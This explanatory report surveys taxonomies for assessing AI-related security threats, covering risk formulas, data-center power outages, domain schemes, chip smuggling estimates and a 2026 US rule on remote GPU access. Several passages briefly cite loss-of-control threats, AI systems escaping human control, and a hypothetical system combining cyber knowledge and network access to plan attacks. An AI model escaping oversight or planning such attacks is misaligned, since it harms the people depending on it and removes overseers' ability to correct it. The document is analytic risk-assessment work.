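# Multi-domain taxonomies for assessing security threats from AI

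## What a threat assessment is and why AI is divided into domains

A threat assessment is a structured judgement of which threats exist, how likely they are and how much they matter. Intelligence services write them about foreign armies and terrorist groups, and utilities write them about substations. Governments and research institutes now write them about artificial intelligence too. Because that subject ranges from chip factories to diplomacy, analysts usually divide the threats using a taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. They call the top-level categories domains. The number and names of the domains vary between documents, but a typical set is compute, electric power, models, alliances and supply chains.

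### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

People who argue about security often use terms such as "threat" and "risk" interchangeably. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* grew out of a dispute over federal grants, $675 million of which went to 50 American urban areas in fiscal year 2004. Some people called a city risky because terrorists preferred it as a target. Others pointed to exposed infrastructure, such as a nuclear plant, or to chemicals stored too close to where people lived. Each group had a point, but they were describing different quantities.

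Suppose a data center, a building full of computers, gets all its electricity through one power line. The threat is anything that might cut the line, such as a saboteur. The vulnerability is the lack of any other supply, which lets one cut stop the whole building. The consequence is that customers lose service and perhaps weeks of work on a new AI model are wasted. Risk combines how likely all this is with how bad it would be. Arresting the saboteur would leave the building just as vulnerable to the next one, while adding a second line on a different route would remove most of the vulnerability even if the saboteur remained free.

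A power outage in March 2025 shows how easily an assessor can misjudge vulnerability. A failure at the North Hyde substation in west London cut off about 67,000 customers. According to NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, three data centers lost power and kept running on backup generators. Heathrow Airport closed for much of the following day, although it had lost only one of its three independent supply points. The problem, according to Airport Industry-News' *Transformer fault confirmed as cause of Heathrow power disruption*, was that switching to the others took about 12 hours. An assessor who only counted supply points would have rated the airport as well protected.

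Nobody attacked North Hyde, so whether there was a "threat" depends on how the word is defined. The US Department of Homeland Security's glossary (DHS 2010) defines a threat as any natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action with the potential to do harm, which would include a failing transformer. But the same glossary also distinguishes threats from hazards by saying that a threat is directed at something and a hazard is not, which is hard to reconcile with the first definition. Intelligence analysts mostly use the narrower sense, in which a threat is an actor. The wider sense is more useful for AI, because much of what can go wrong with a data center's power involves no adversary.

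An assessor also has to specify whose vulnerability is being assessed. In July 2026 a transmission line failed in northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, and many of them switched to backup power at the same moment. TechNews' *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that demand suddenly fell by more than 3 gigawatts, about 3% of the load on the regional grid, PJM. Voltage and frequency fluctuated as far away as Chicago, and the grid took about ten minutes to recover. Switching to backup power protected the data centers but disrupted the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, notes that NERC, the North American grid reliability body, had already investigated a similar event in 2024, and expects mandatory rules on how data centers respond to such disturbances.

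### Two ways to break the problem down

Analysts who study hostile actors commonly write threat as intent times capability. RAND treats both as necessary. For example, a group that wants to cut a power line but cannot reach it poses no threat, and neither does a foreign navy that could cut it but does not want to. DHS makes the same distinction by reserving the word "adversary" for someone who may have the intent but not the means. The formula is mostly a way of saying that a threat requires both, since intent has no unit of measurement and cannot literally be multiplied.

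Anyone who uses this decomposition assumes that there is an actor with aims, that analysts can judge the aims and the means separately, and that a change in one does not affect the other. The last assumption is weak, because a government that acquires a new capability may well find a use for it. Aims are also harder to observe than equipment, and RAND's researchers thought threat was probably the most uncertain part of any terrorism estimate. The scheme excludes storms and worn-out transformers, which have no aims. Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is hard to fit into the scheme because people disagree about whether such a system could have intentions in the relevant sense.

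The other standard decomposition is risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a lesson from the US disaster agency, presents it as a widely used approach, and *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, found that the literature is organized around the same three factors. RAND gives each an exact meaning, for a given target, type of attack and period:

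- Threat = P(attack occurs)
- Vulnerability = P(attack results in damage, given that it occurs)
- Consequence = E(damage, given that an attack occurs and results in damage)

Here P is a probability and E is an expected value, or average. The product of the three terms is the expected damage over the period. Analysts still consider intent and capability when they estimate the probability of an attack.

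For example, suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that someone attacks the data center's line, a 50% chance that the attack stops the building, and a loss of $200 million if it does. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $2 million a year. If a second line cuts the 50% to 5%, the risk falls to $200,000 a year, and the owner can compare the $1.8 million annual reduction with the price of the second line. According to RAND, this method lets analysts compare very different targets in one unit and match each factor to a kind of remedy: intelligence work for the threat, hardening for the vulnerability, and emergency preparation for the consequence.

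The formula relies on assumptions that don't always hold. RAND's researchers use an average partly for simplicity, but they acknowledge that it can badly misrepresent rare and extreme events. Adding up risks across many targets also requires the risks to be independent. RAND gives a nuclear attack on a city as a counterexample, because it would change the risk to everything else in the area of damage.

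The most interesting criticism is of the assumption that the attacker will not react. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that methods suited to earthquakes and machinery go wrong when the source of danger can think. They imagine defenders who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. The attacker therefore picks the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong.

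*Danger Zone* replies that such an attacker would have to know how the defenders assign their probabilities, and that the argument, taken to its conclusion, would rule out calculating probabilities at all. That is a reasonable answer to the five-attack case, but it doesn't address another example in the same paper, where the attacker never sees the defenders' analysis. An attack on target A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on target B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders can cut that toll to 100,000 at one target or to 200,000 at each. A conventional analysis would put the whole defense at B, because the attacker seems likely to choose it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, and will attack A if it would not. Then defending B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defense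 saves 576,000.

The gap is modest, and Brown and Cox show that it disappears if the attacker's research is not very informative. Still, the better choice changed even though the defenders' plans never leaked. It seems fair to trust the formula more for transformer faults than for sabotage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already questioned how well methods based on the formula guide spending, and multiplying scores from 1 to 5 instead of real probabilities adds further problems.

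### The five domains in brief

Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, thousands of specialized chips process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers. The trained model also needs chips to answer users' questions. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) thought that skill in building models was already so widespread that computing power might be what separates countries.

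Electric power is a separate domain because the chips need a large and steady supply. In the Virginia event, the load that disappeared within moments roughly equaled the output of three large nuclear reactors.

Training produces a model, which consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers. These can be stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access, while others release open-weight models that anyone can download. Zelikow and colleagues warn that bad actors will strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

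Alliances matter because no country makes everything that advanced AI requires. Allied governments share intelligence, test models together, and try to coordinate export controls, the legal limits on selling or supplying goods and services to foreign buyers. These controls may have little effect if one ally declines to enforce them.

Supply chains are the sequences of firms that turn raw materials into working machines, including chip designers, makers of chipmaking equipment, factories and assemblers. Some steps are chokepoints because so few suppliers can perform them that losing those suppliers would stop the chain. A chip counts as part of the supply chain before it arrives and as compute once it is in a rack, so a taxonomy needs a rule for the boundary between the two domains.

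### Three meanings of "AI security threat"

These domains are mostly things a country has or needs. They don't specify what kind of harm an analyst is worried about, and the phrase "AI security threat" covers at least three kinds.

Some threats harm a country's AI assets, such as when a spy copies a company's model weights or a saboteur attacks a power line that AI systems rely on. In other cases, people use AI to do harm, or an AI system does harm that nobody intended. For example, criminals might use a model to break into a hospital's network, or a developer might lose control of a system it built. Other threats involve no attack. A country's ministries may depend on a rival's models, which the rival can withdraw, or the country may fall so far behind in AI that its armed forces and industries cannot keep up.

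If an American company trains a much better model than anyone else has, the United States is less likely to fall behind, but the model's weights become more attractive to thieves and malicious users could do more damage. An assessor who had given models a single threat rating of "high" the year before would now have to both raise and lower it. Remedies can conflict as well. Publishing the weights would free friendly countries from dependence on a rival's products, but it would also give up most of the means of preventing misuse.

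Many lists mix three concerns: harm done with or by AI, losing a race, and protecting assets. Zelikow and colleagues, whose paper has "threat assessment" in its subtitle, ask governments to evaluate two threats of the first kind, hostile people and states armed with the most advanced models and loss of control of a highly capable one. But much of their urgency comes from the fear that Americans wrongly assume they are far ahead, which is a worry about losing a race. Their agenda for working with companies also includes access to electric power and the defense of data centers, which is about protecting assets. They were writing a policy agenda, and a government would need to attend to all of it. The mixing becomes a problem when someone turns such an agenda into a list and rates the entries against one another.

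The Virginia outage fits none of the three meanings well, because no AI asset was harmed, no model misbehaved and no foreign country was involved.

### Why analysts divide the subject at all

Military staffs have long divided complicated situations into named categories. Under American joint doctrine, they describe the setting of an operation as connected systems: political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure, or PMESII. Business planners use a similar framework, PEST (political, economic, social, technological), which Francis Aguilar developed in 1967. Military staffs describe the setting first and evaluate the adversary in a separate step. A list of AI domains likewise describes the setting, and analysts still have to ask who might do what to each part of it.

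The simplest reason to divide AI into domains is coverage, since a fixed list makes people look at things nobody has been worrying about. This matters more when an opponent adapts, a problem DHS calls threat shifting. If one of several neighboring government buildings gets barriers, for example, attackers may choose another. A government that guarded its model weights closely but forgot its electrical transformers would invite the same response. Partial protection still has some value because, as DHS notes, a shift can use up an attacker's time and resources or lead them to a less damaging target.

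Dividing AI threats into domains also lets specialists work without waiting for one another. An engineer who knows whether a substation has a spare transformer is unlikely to know whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, and neither the engineer nor a biologist can say whether an allied parliament would accept new export controls. The drawback is that nobody tends to be responsible for threats that span several domains.

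Another purpose of a threat assessment is to track risk from year to year, which RAND's researchers argue shows whether current efforts are working and where new dangers are emerging. The categories and the measure of risk have to stay the same for the years to be comparable. In an example from DHS, car accidents fall from 800 one year to 100 the next, but trips fall from 100,000 to 10,000, so the accident rate rises from 0.8% to 1%. Data-center outages will likewise need to be measured against the number of data centers as that number grows.

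Finally, sorting threats into categories makes it easier to assign responsibility for them. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to name one or more institutions to lead the most sensitive evaluations, and official assessments often follow existing agency lines. This is convenient when a category matches an agency's work, so an energy ministry can cover electricity and a foreign ministry can cover alliances. It works less well for subjects such as export controls on chips, which affect compute, supply chains and alliances together. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers these controls regardless of how an analyst categorizes them.

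## How the domains are chosen

The same threat can correctly be placed in different domains, depending on the principle used to divide them, and published lists of AI threats differ so much partly because their writers chose different principles. Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer to copy the weights of a new AI model. One analyst might file the theft under models, because the company lost one, and another under hostile states, because one of them arranged it. An analyst who sorts threats by the harm they do might choose cyberattacks, if the thieves want the model for that purpose. Analysts could also sort the theft by the stage in the model's life when it happened, which is after training and before release, or by the agency responsible for handling it, which in the United States would probably be the FBI.

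### Five dividing principles

Many lists start from assets or production inputs, which helps identify what a country must protect or acquire. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *The End to End Spectrum of AI Dominance* (2025), a brief on the race between the United States and China, names three building blocks: compute and data centers, energy, and critical supply chain components. The list is a sensible way to compare two countries' capacity because analysts can count data centers and power plants, but it leaves out models and what people do with them.

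*The Invisible Backbone* also starts from assets. In it, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. It divides AI into four components, which are model development and software ("brains"), data centers and their hardware ("brawn"), chip design and manufacturing ("building blocks"), and the systems that bring AI services to customers ("benefit delivery"). Electricity is not a component, but outside infrastructure counts as part of the AI sector if it was built specifically for AI computing or becomes an inherent part of that computing during operations. A power plant on a data center's campus therefore counts, while the public grid remains a separate sector on which AI depends. The second condition is looser than the first, because no data center runs for long without the grid and someone could call the whole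 grid inherent. Still, two analysts who applied the rule would agree on most cases.

Dividing by actor works better for questions about motive and deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that slip out of human control. The same policy won't work on all three. A government may be able to deter a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, but for terrorists the paper relies on keeping advanced chips and model weights out of their reach. A drawback of dividing by actor is that it splits up the discussion of each asset. The paper covers chips once when it calls on governments to track shipments and stop smuggling, and again when it calls for factories at home. It also leaves out accidents, as does any scheme that requires an adversary.

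People who protect the public usually want to know what kind of harm to expect. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026), a project led from MIT, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems with goals of their own. A regulator can use such a list to check which laws already apply to each entry, but it is much less useful to someone guarding a substation. The repository includes electricity as an environmental harm because data centers use so much of it, whereas the typical five-domain list includes it as something AI might run short of.

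The repository has a second classification, which records who or what causes each risk, whether the result was intended, and whether it occurs before or after a system's deployment. Dividing risks by stage helps developers see when a safeguard has to work, since a test before release can't catch a problem that only appears in use. Slattery and colleagues found that 62% of the risks they coded arose after deployment and only 13% before, with the rest spanning both or unspecified. They worry that the literature's emphasis on deployed systems may hide dangers in development. They acknowledge that the stages are simplified, since companies release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. A flaw that arises while engineers retrain a model already in use belongs to both stages.

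Finally, a government can divide threats by the agency that must respond. If AI became a critical infrastructure sector, as ARI wants, the government could name a lead agency for it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has proposed four conditions for a sector: its assets must serve common functions, disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risks, and coordination must bring real benefits. The last two depend on the government as much as on the technology, so a new law could remove a subject from the list even if the danger had not changed. It therefore seems wise to keep the list of threats separate from the list of responses. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) does this for the accounts and credentials that AI systems use to access other software. It sorts 37 risks into eight domains and has a separate set of six domains for governing them.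 The governance domains are based on features expected to last, such as who is accountable for an account, because categories tied to this year's technology soon go out of date.

### Six schemes compared

Two more schemes mix these principles. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes six layers of security for data centers and divides the measures for each layer into technical, corporate and governmental. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, investigated for the firm Gladstone AI what a national project to build superintelligence would have to secure. Their headings cover, in order, data centers, the staff of AI companies, control of the AI, and the chain of command above it.

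| Scheme | Main categories | Dividing principle |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Model development and software; compute infrastructure; hardware design and manufacturing; operation and delivery | Production input, with the finished service added |
| Silverado Policy Accelerator | Compute and data centers; energy; critical supply chain components | Production input |
| Lee | Hardware and compute; network and storage; model and data; software and application; physical access; geopolitical | Mostly the part of a data center that needs defending; "geopolitical" concerns who attacks and where the building stands |
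| Harris and Harris | Data center security; AI model developer security; AI control; chain of command | Mixed: a place, an organization, a technical problem and a line of authority |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rival states; rogue actors; uncontrolled AI systems | Actor |
| Slattery and colleagues | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; AI system safety, failures and limitations | Mostly type of harm; some domains are named for a cause |

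The taxonomies with three domains come closest to following a single principle. The longer ones mix principles, usually for a good reason. Lee's first five layers would describe a data center in any country, but she also wanted to cover state-sponsored attackers and the risks of building in particular countries, which are not parts of a data center. Even the MIT repository, which describes its domains as a classification by effects, has a domain for "malicious actors", who are a cause rather than an effect.

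### Testing the five-domain list

People who build taxonomies largely agree on what makes a good one. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), which classifies the methods AI agents use to exchange messages, follows a widely used set of criteria. Within each dimension, the categories should be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every item fits exactly one. The taxonomy should also be short enough to remember but detailed enough to tell items apart. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) adds reliability, which means that different people put the same item in the same category. These criteria are not an exact test, and the protocol paper treats its own as subjective conditions for deciding when to stop developing the taxonomy.

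The list of compute, electric power, models, alliances and supply chains does not follow a single dividing principle. Compute and power are inputs, a model is a product, an alliance is a relation between states, and a supply chain is a flow of goods involved in everything else on the list. *Antipatterns in Software Classification Taxonomies* (2022) calls this fault "mixed taxonomies" and gives the example of software labels that include both programming languages and areas of application. A hospital's scheduling program written in Python would fit two of those labels, and rewording either label would not remove the overlap.

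This mixture makes the domains overlap. The problem is worst for supply chains, which can include most of the other domains if an analyst defines them broadly. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, counts advanced chips, networking equipment, software, computing resources, data and models as the core of the AI supply chain. She also wants policymakers to treat the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a supply chain question, because depending on another country's models resembles depending on its telecommunications equipment. The comparison is fair, but her definition would make compute and models subcategories of supply chains.

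*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI agents in workplaces, estimates the overlap between its categories by scoring the similarity of their written definitions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning, which suggests that the definitions are distinct. The five-domain list would probably do well on such a test too, because definitions of "alliances" and "compute" have few words in common. However, one event can satisfy two very different definitions, and detecting that overlap requires sorting events into the categories as well as comparing the definitions.

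The list has obvious gaps, with no clear place for training data, skilled staff or loss of control. But the coverage of a longer list is easy to overrate. Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 of their 1,725 risks, or 87%, to a domain, and the rest either lacked the necessary detail or did not meet their definition of a risk. However, they had tested their categories on the same risks and modified them until they fit well, so the figure is little evidence of how the scheme would handle a threat that nobody had yet written down. *Large Language Models as Software Components* (2024) offers somewhat stronger evidence for its own, much smaller taxonomy, which also accommodated examples that had not been used to build it.

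The repository is better evidence of what other frameworks cover. The frameworks it draws on covered an average of 8 of its 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Only 7% included risks from interactions between AI systems. These differences partly reflect the experience of the people who built each framework. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which grew out of audits of more than fifty AI systems, describes its structure as "a residue of practice, not a neutral partition of the risk space". Its most developed categories are the ones the auditors had to test repeatedly. Experience probably shapes national security lists too, where compute may be prominent partly because governments have spent years arguing about chip exports.

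The domains also differ in breadth. Electric power is one industry, while supply chains include mines, chemical plants, chip factories and shipping lines on several continents. An analyst who gives each domain a page will cover transformers in far more detail than any single step in making a chip.

So the list fails every classical test to some degree. A new team can still divide its reading by these five headings without much harm, and may even benefit when two people look at the same problem. The failures become serious when someone counts the threats in each domain, compares the counts from year to year, or uses them to assign responsibility.

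### One event in three domains

AI processors need fast memory chips beside them to hold the data they are working on. Suppose a country buys most of these chips from an ally, and the ally's government stops issuing export licenses for six months. Server makers run out of them, and companies can install only half the new AI servers they had planned.

An analyst who covers alliances would record this as a failure of cooperation between friendly governments. A supply chain analyst would record it as a chokepoint, since few other firms make suitable memory, and a compute analyst would record it as a shortage of working machines. Each description would be accurate and complete, but a director who read all three might think three things had gone wrong. There are at least three ways to deal with this overlap.

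One way to assign a threat to a domain is to code it by its first cause. An ally's export ban then belongs to alliances, which points to the diplomats who could end it. But the first cause is hard to identify, because the ally may have been retaliating for a tariff or responding to a threat from a third country. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* describes a similar dispute over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. The Dutch government moved to take control of the company's European facility, and China then put export controls on its chips. A Dutch official could trace the trouble to the Chinese controls, and a Chinese official could trace it to the Dutch intervention. Analysts can agree on a rule for where to stop, such as the last decision anyone made before shipments stopped, but they are then no longer coding by first cause.

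Coding by cause also separates events that call for the same preparation. If an earthquake had closed the memory factories for six months, the entry would move to the supply chain domain, even though the shortage would be the same and a stockpile would have helped just as much.

Another option is to code threats by the asset harmed, which puts both the export ban and the earthquake under compute. People are more likely to agree on what stopped working than on why, so this rule should give more consistent results and make figures easier to compare from year to year. But it would leave the supply chain domain almost empty, because nearly every supply chain threat ends in damage to something else. The alliances domain would cover only damage to the relationship itself, such as the loss of shared intelligence. An analyst who applied the rule strictly would be left with little beyond compute,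 power and models.

The third remedy is to allow several tags, so that the export ban carries all three labels and anyone searching for one of them will find it. In Lee's scheme, training data similarly needs protection at the model and data layer against hackers, at the physical layer against intruders, and at the geopolitical layer against states that want it for their own AI programs. This is useful to a defender, who has to take all of those precautions anyway.

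Tags are less useful for counting. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) examines a taxonomy of AI agents' mistakes that has separate categories for deviating from a task and for not following instructions. In one case, an agent skipped a required search and answered from what it already knew, and the mistake received both labels. Another annotator could reasonably have chosen just one of them, so the number of errors in each category depends partly on who did the labeling. Threat analysts would have the same problem with "alliances" and "supply chains" unless they had written rules for when each tag applies. It is also not obvious who should handle a threat with three tags.

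It may be better to classify each threat in several columns than to rely on a single list. The MIT repository has separate columns for the entity that causes a risk, the intent and the timing, and allows exactly one value in each. The export ban could be recorded in the same way, with an allied government as the actor, memory imports as the route, compute as the asset harmed, and the foreign ministry as the lead responder. These entries don't overlap, and an analyst can sort by whichever column suits the question. However, each threat takes more work to record, and the result is harder to read. *Large Language Models as Software Components* gave up mutual exclusivity in two of its dimensions largely for this reason, on the grounds that a single dimension with several permitted answers was more intuitive. Ministers are also likely to want a handful of headings, which means someone still has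 to pick a main column. The asset harmed seems the safest choice for tracking trends, and the actor or the responder for assigning work.

Analysts should test whichever rule they choose by having two people sort the same threats independently and comparing the results. This is not yet common, even in careful projects. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can use their categories reliably.

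### The case for deliberate overlap

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) intentionally let their categories overlap, because AI risks are interconnected and often don't fit within strict boundaries. They think overlap gives more comprehensive coverage and makes interactions easier to analyze. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* adapts a method that engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents in nuclear plants and spacecraft. It examines an AI system under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what access and surroundings it has, and which parts of society it could affect.

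The argument for overlapping categories is that they make borderline threats less likely to be missed. If every threat must belong to exactly one category, each team has a reason to assume that a borderline case is someone else's, and it may go unrecorded. If categories overlap, two teams may both record it, and an assessor can merge the duplicates afterwards. One example of an interaction between categories is a system that combines advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network. Together, these could let it plan sophisticated attacks that would be impossible with only one or two of them, so someone who assessed each category separately might find nothing alarming.

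This argument is persuasive while people are looking for threats, but weaker once they start adding them up. The method ends in a report card with combined risk estimates, so assessors need to remove duplicates before combining anything. In the memory-chip case, it would make sense to let all three analysts report the export ban and then enter it once in the final register. Overlaps throughout the five-domain list are likewise tolerable during the search, but much less so in the final register.

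### How much detail

Brackett argues that officials who define the AI supply chain too broadly can't set priorities, because nearly everything qualifies, while those who define it too narrowly fail to anticipate some of the risks. Her example of too narrow a focus is American policy on chips, which has concentrated on the most advanced graphics processors, best known for training AI, and largely overlooked field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits customers can rearrange after purchase. Defense systems and telecommunications networks rely on FPGAs. Factories make them with older processes, in which China has built huge state-backed capacity, so an analyst who extrapolated from the most advanced chips would look for the danger in the wrong place. Brackett recommends that the government specify which components each of its AI initiatives covers. That seems more practical than waiting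 for everyone to accept one definition, since protecting power lines and controlling chip exports require different scopes.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) uses a much more detailed framework, developed at the University of Cambridge, which divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. An element is a distinct input, service or enabling condition, such as helium, chip design or data center capacity. Liu and Turobov looked for these elements in 117 official documents on policy and regulation from the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and most of the 47 countries and territories they studied. About a third of all references to elements concerned just four of them: public subsidies and investment, standards and governance bodies, rules about where data is hosted, and specialized or national datasets. A third of the elements did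 not appear in any document.

Some of this imbalance is natural, since governments write about what they do, such as granting subsidies and setting standards. A document that omits helium is not necessarily wrong. But an analyst who took the domains of a threat assessment from existing policy papers would inherit their omissions and have no way to notice them.

The framework also separates where a company is based from where the work takes place, a distinction that a heading such as "supply chains" usually blurs. Liu and Turobov count a country as holding a position in an element if a company headquartered there supplies it, or if the work takes place on its territory. Companies based in Switzerland account for nine positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but Vietnam's territory hosts four, including plants that assemble and test chips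 for other firms. A flood in Vietnam could therefore interrupt work that a list of Vietnamese companies would barely show, while pressure on a Swiss company could affect factories in other countries. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity.

These counts measure breadth, not importance. Several companies that supply the same element count as one position, and so does a single company with no competitors. A country with one position at a chokepoint may have more leverage than a country with nine easily replaceable ones, so an assessor still has to judge how important each position is.

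Finer categories also create more possible interactions. Five domains form 10 pairs, which a small team could discuss in an afternoon. The repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs, and the 137 Cambridge elements form 9,316. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that they cannot have both great depth and broad coverage, and they choose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The upper three levels of their five-level taxonomy aim at broad coverage, while the lower two hold example hazards that assessors must add to for the system they are assessing. An AI threat assessment could be built the same way, with a few stable domains at the top for ministers and budgets and a longer list underneath that specialists revise. The lower list would include an entry for memory chips, with details of who makes them, where, and which other entries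 depend on them.

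## Compute, electric power and supply chains

Compute, electric power and supply chains are the easiest of the five domains to measure because they consist mostly of physical things that companies buy and use. Analysts can count processors, gigawatts and factories more easily than they can measure trust between allies, but they still have to decide whose total each item belongs to. For chips, that decision became a matter of US law in November 2026.

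### Who has the compute

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that could do the same computing in the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. It also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from these and other cloud companies.

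A country's security may be threatened if it loses computing power it relies on, or if a rival gains computing power that it could use for military planning or intelligence analysis. Concentrated ownership makes it easier to keep chips from a rival, since regulators have only a few large owners to watch, but a failure at one company could then affect a large share of AI users at once. Some individual sites are also very large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

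China's share of the world's AI compute depends on how analysts count it. Since 2022, about 10% of the total has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Counting by purchases puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may have added another 3%, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad, which a count of chips inside China would also miss, makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

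The smuggling figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false reports and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the volume each one handled. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

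Smuggled chips could therefore make up between about a fifth and more than half of the compute inside China. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which the researchers thought could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. They chose a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two methods also rely on some of the same journalism and probably count some of the same chips, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Still, the estimate is good enough to show that smuggling matters to China but has not closed the compute gap with the United States. The central figure is about equal to the compute that a single American developer, xAI, had at the time.

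Analysts often look for smuggling by comparing records that should match. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Billing records can mislead. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from about 15% in late 2023 to around 22%, but more than 99% of the equipment billed there went elsewhere, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on Chinese companies' use of computing power in Southeast Asia.

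Export licenses are an equally poor guide to deliveries. Records from a House committee show that American officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that American policymakers are increasingly interested in technical methods for checking a chip's location. These methods would help regulators notice when a chip has left the data center it was sold to. They would reveal much less about a chip that stays at its declared location while a company in another country uses it over the internet.

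### The rule on chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent processors in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). People in the data center business told Caijing that many Chinese developers had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home, since running a model takes less computing power than training it. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its model on an Nvidia cluster in Thailand to get around the controls.

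A new rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for a local customer and then freely rent them to a Chinese one. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

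The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. At that rate, the new threshold is about 760 H100s, well under 1% of a leading AI supercomputer. Operators must also add up the capacity of linked data centers, so they cannot stay below the limit by spreading one customer's computing across several sites.

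Suppose an American investment firm owns a data center in Malaysia and leases it to a Chinese company. Its chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. The rule uses all three criteria. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil (location), but excludes qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parents from this requirement (ownership). Its remote-access provision depends on the customer (use). Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023, BIS has applied a headquarters test to companies that acquire chips. Renting them can now require a license too.

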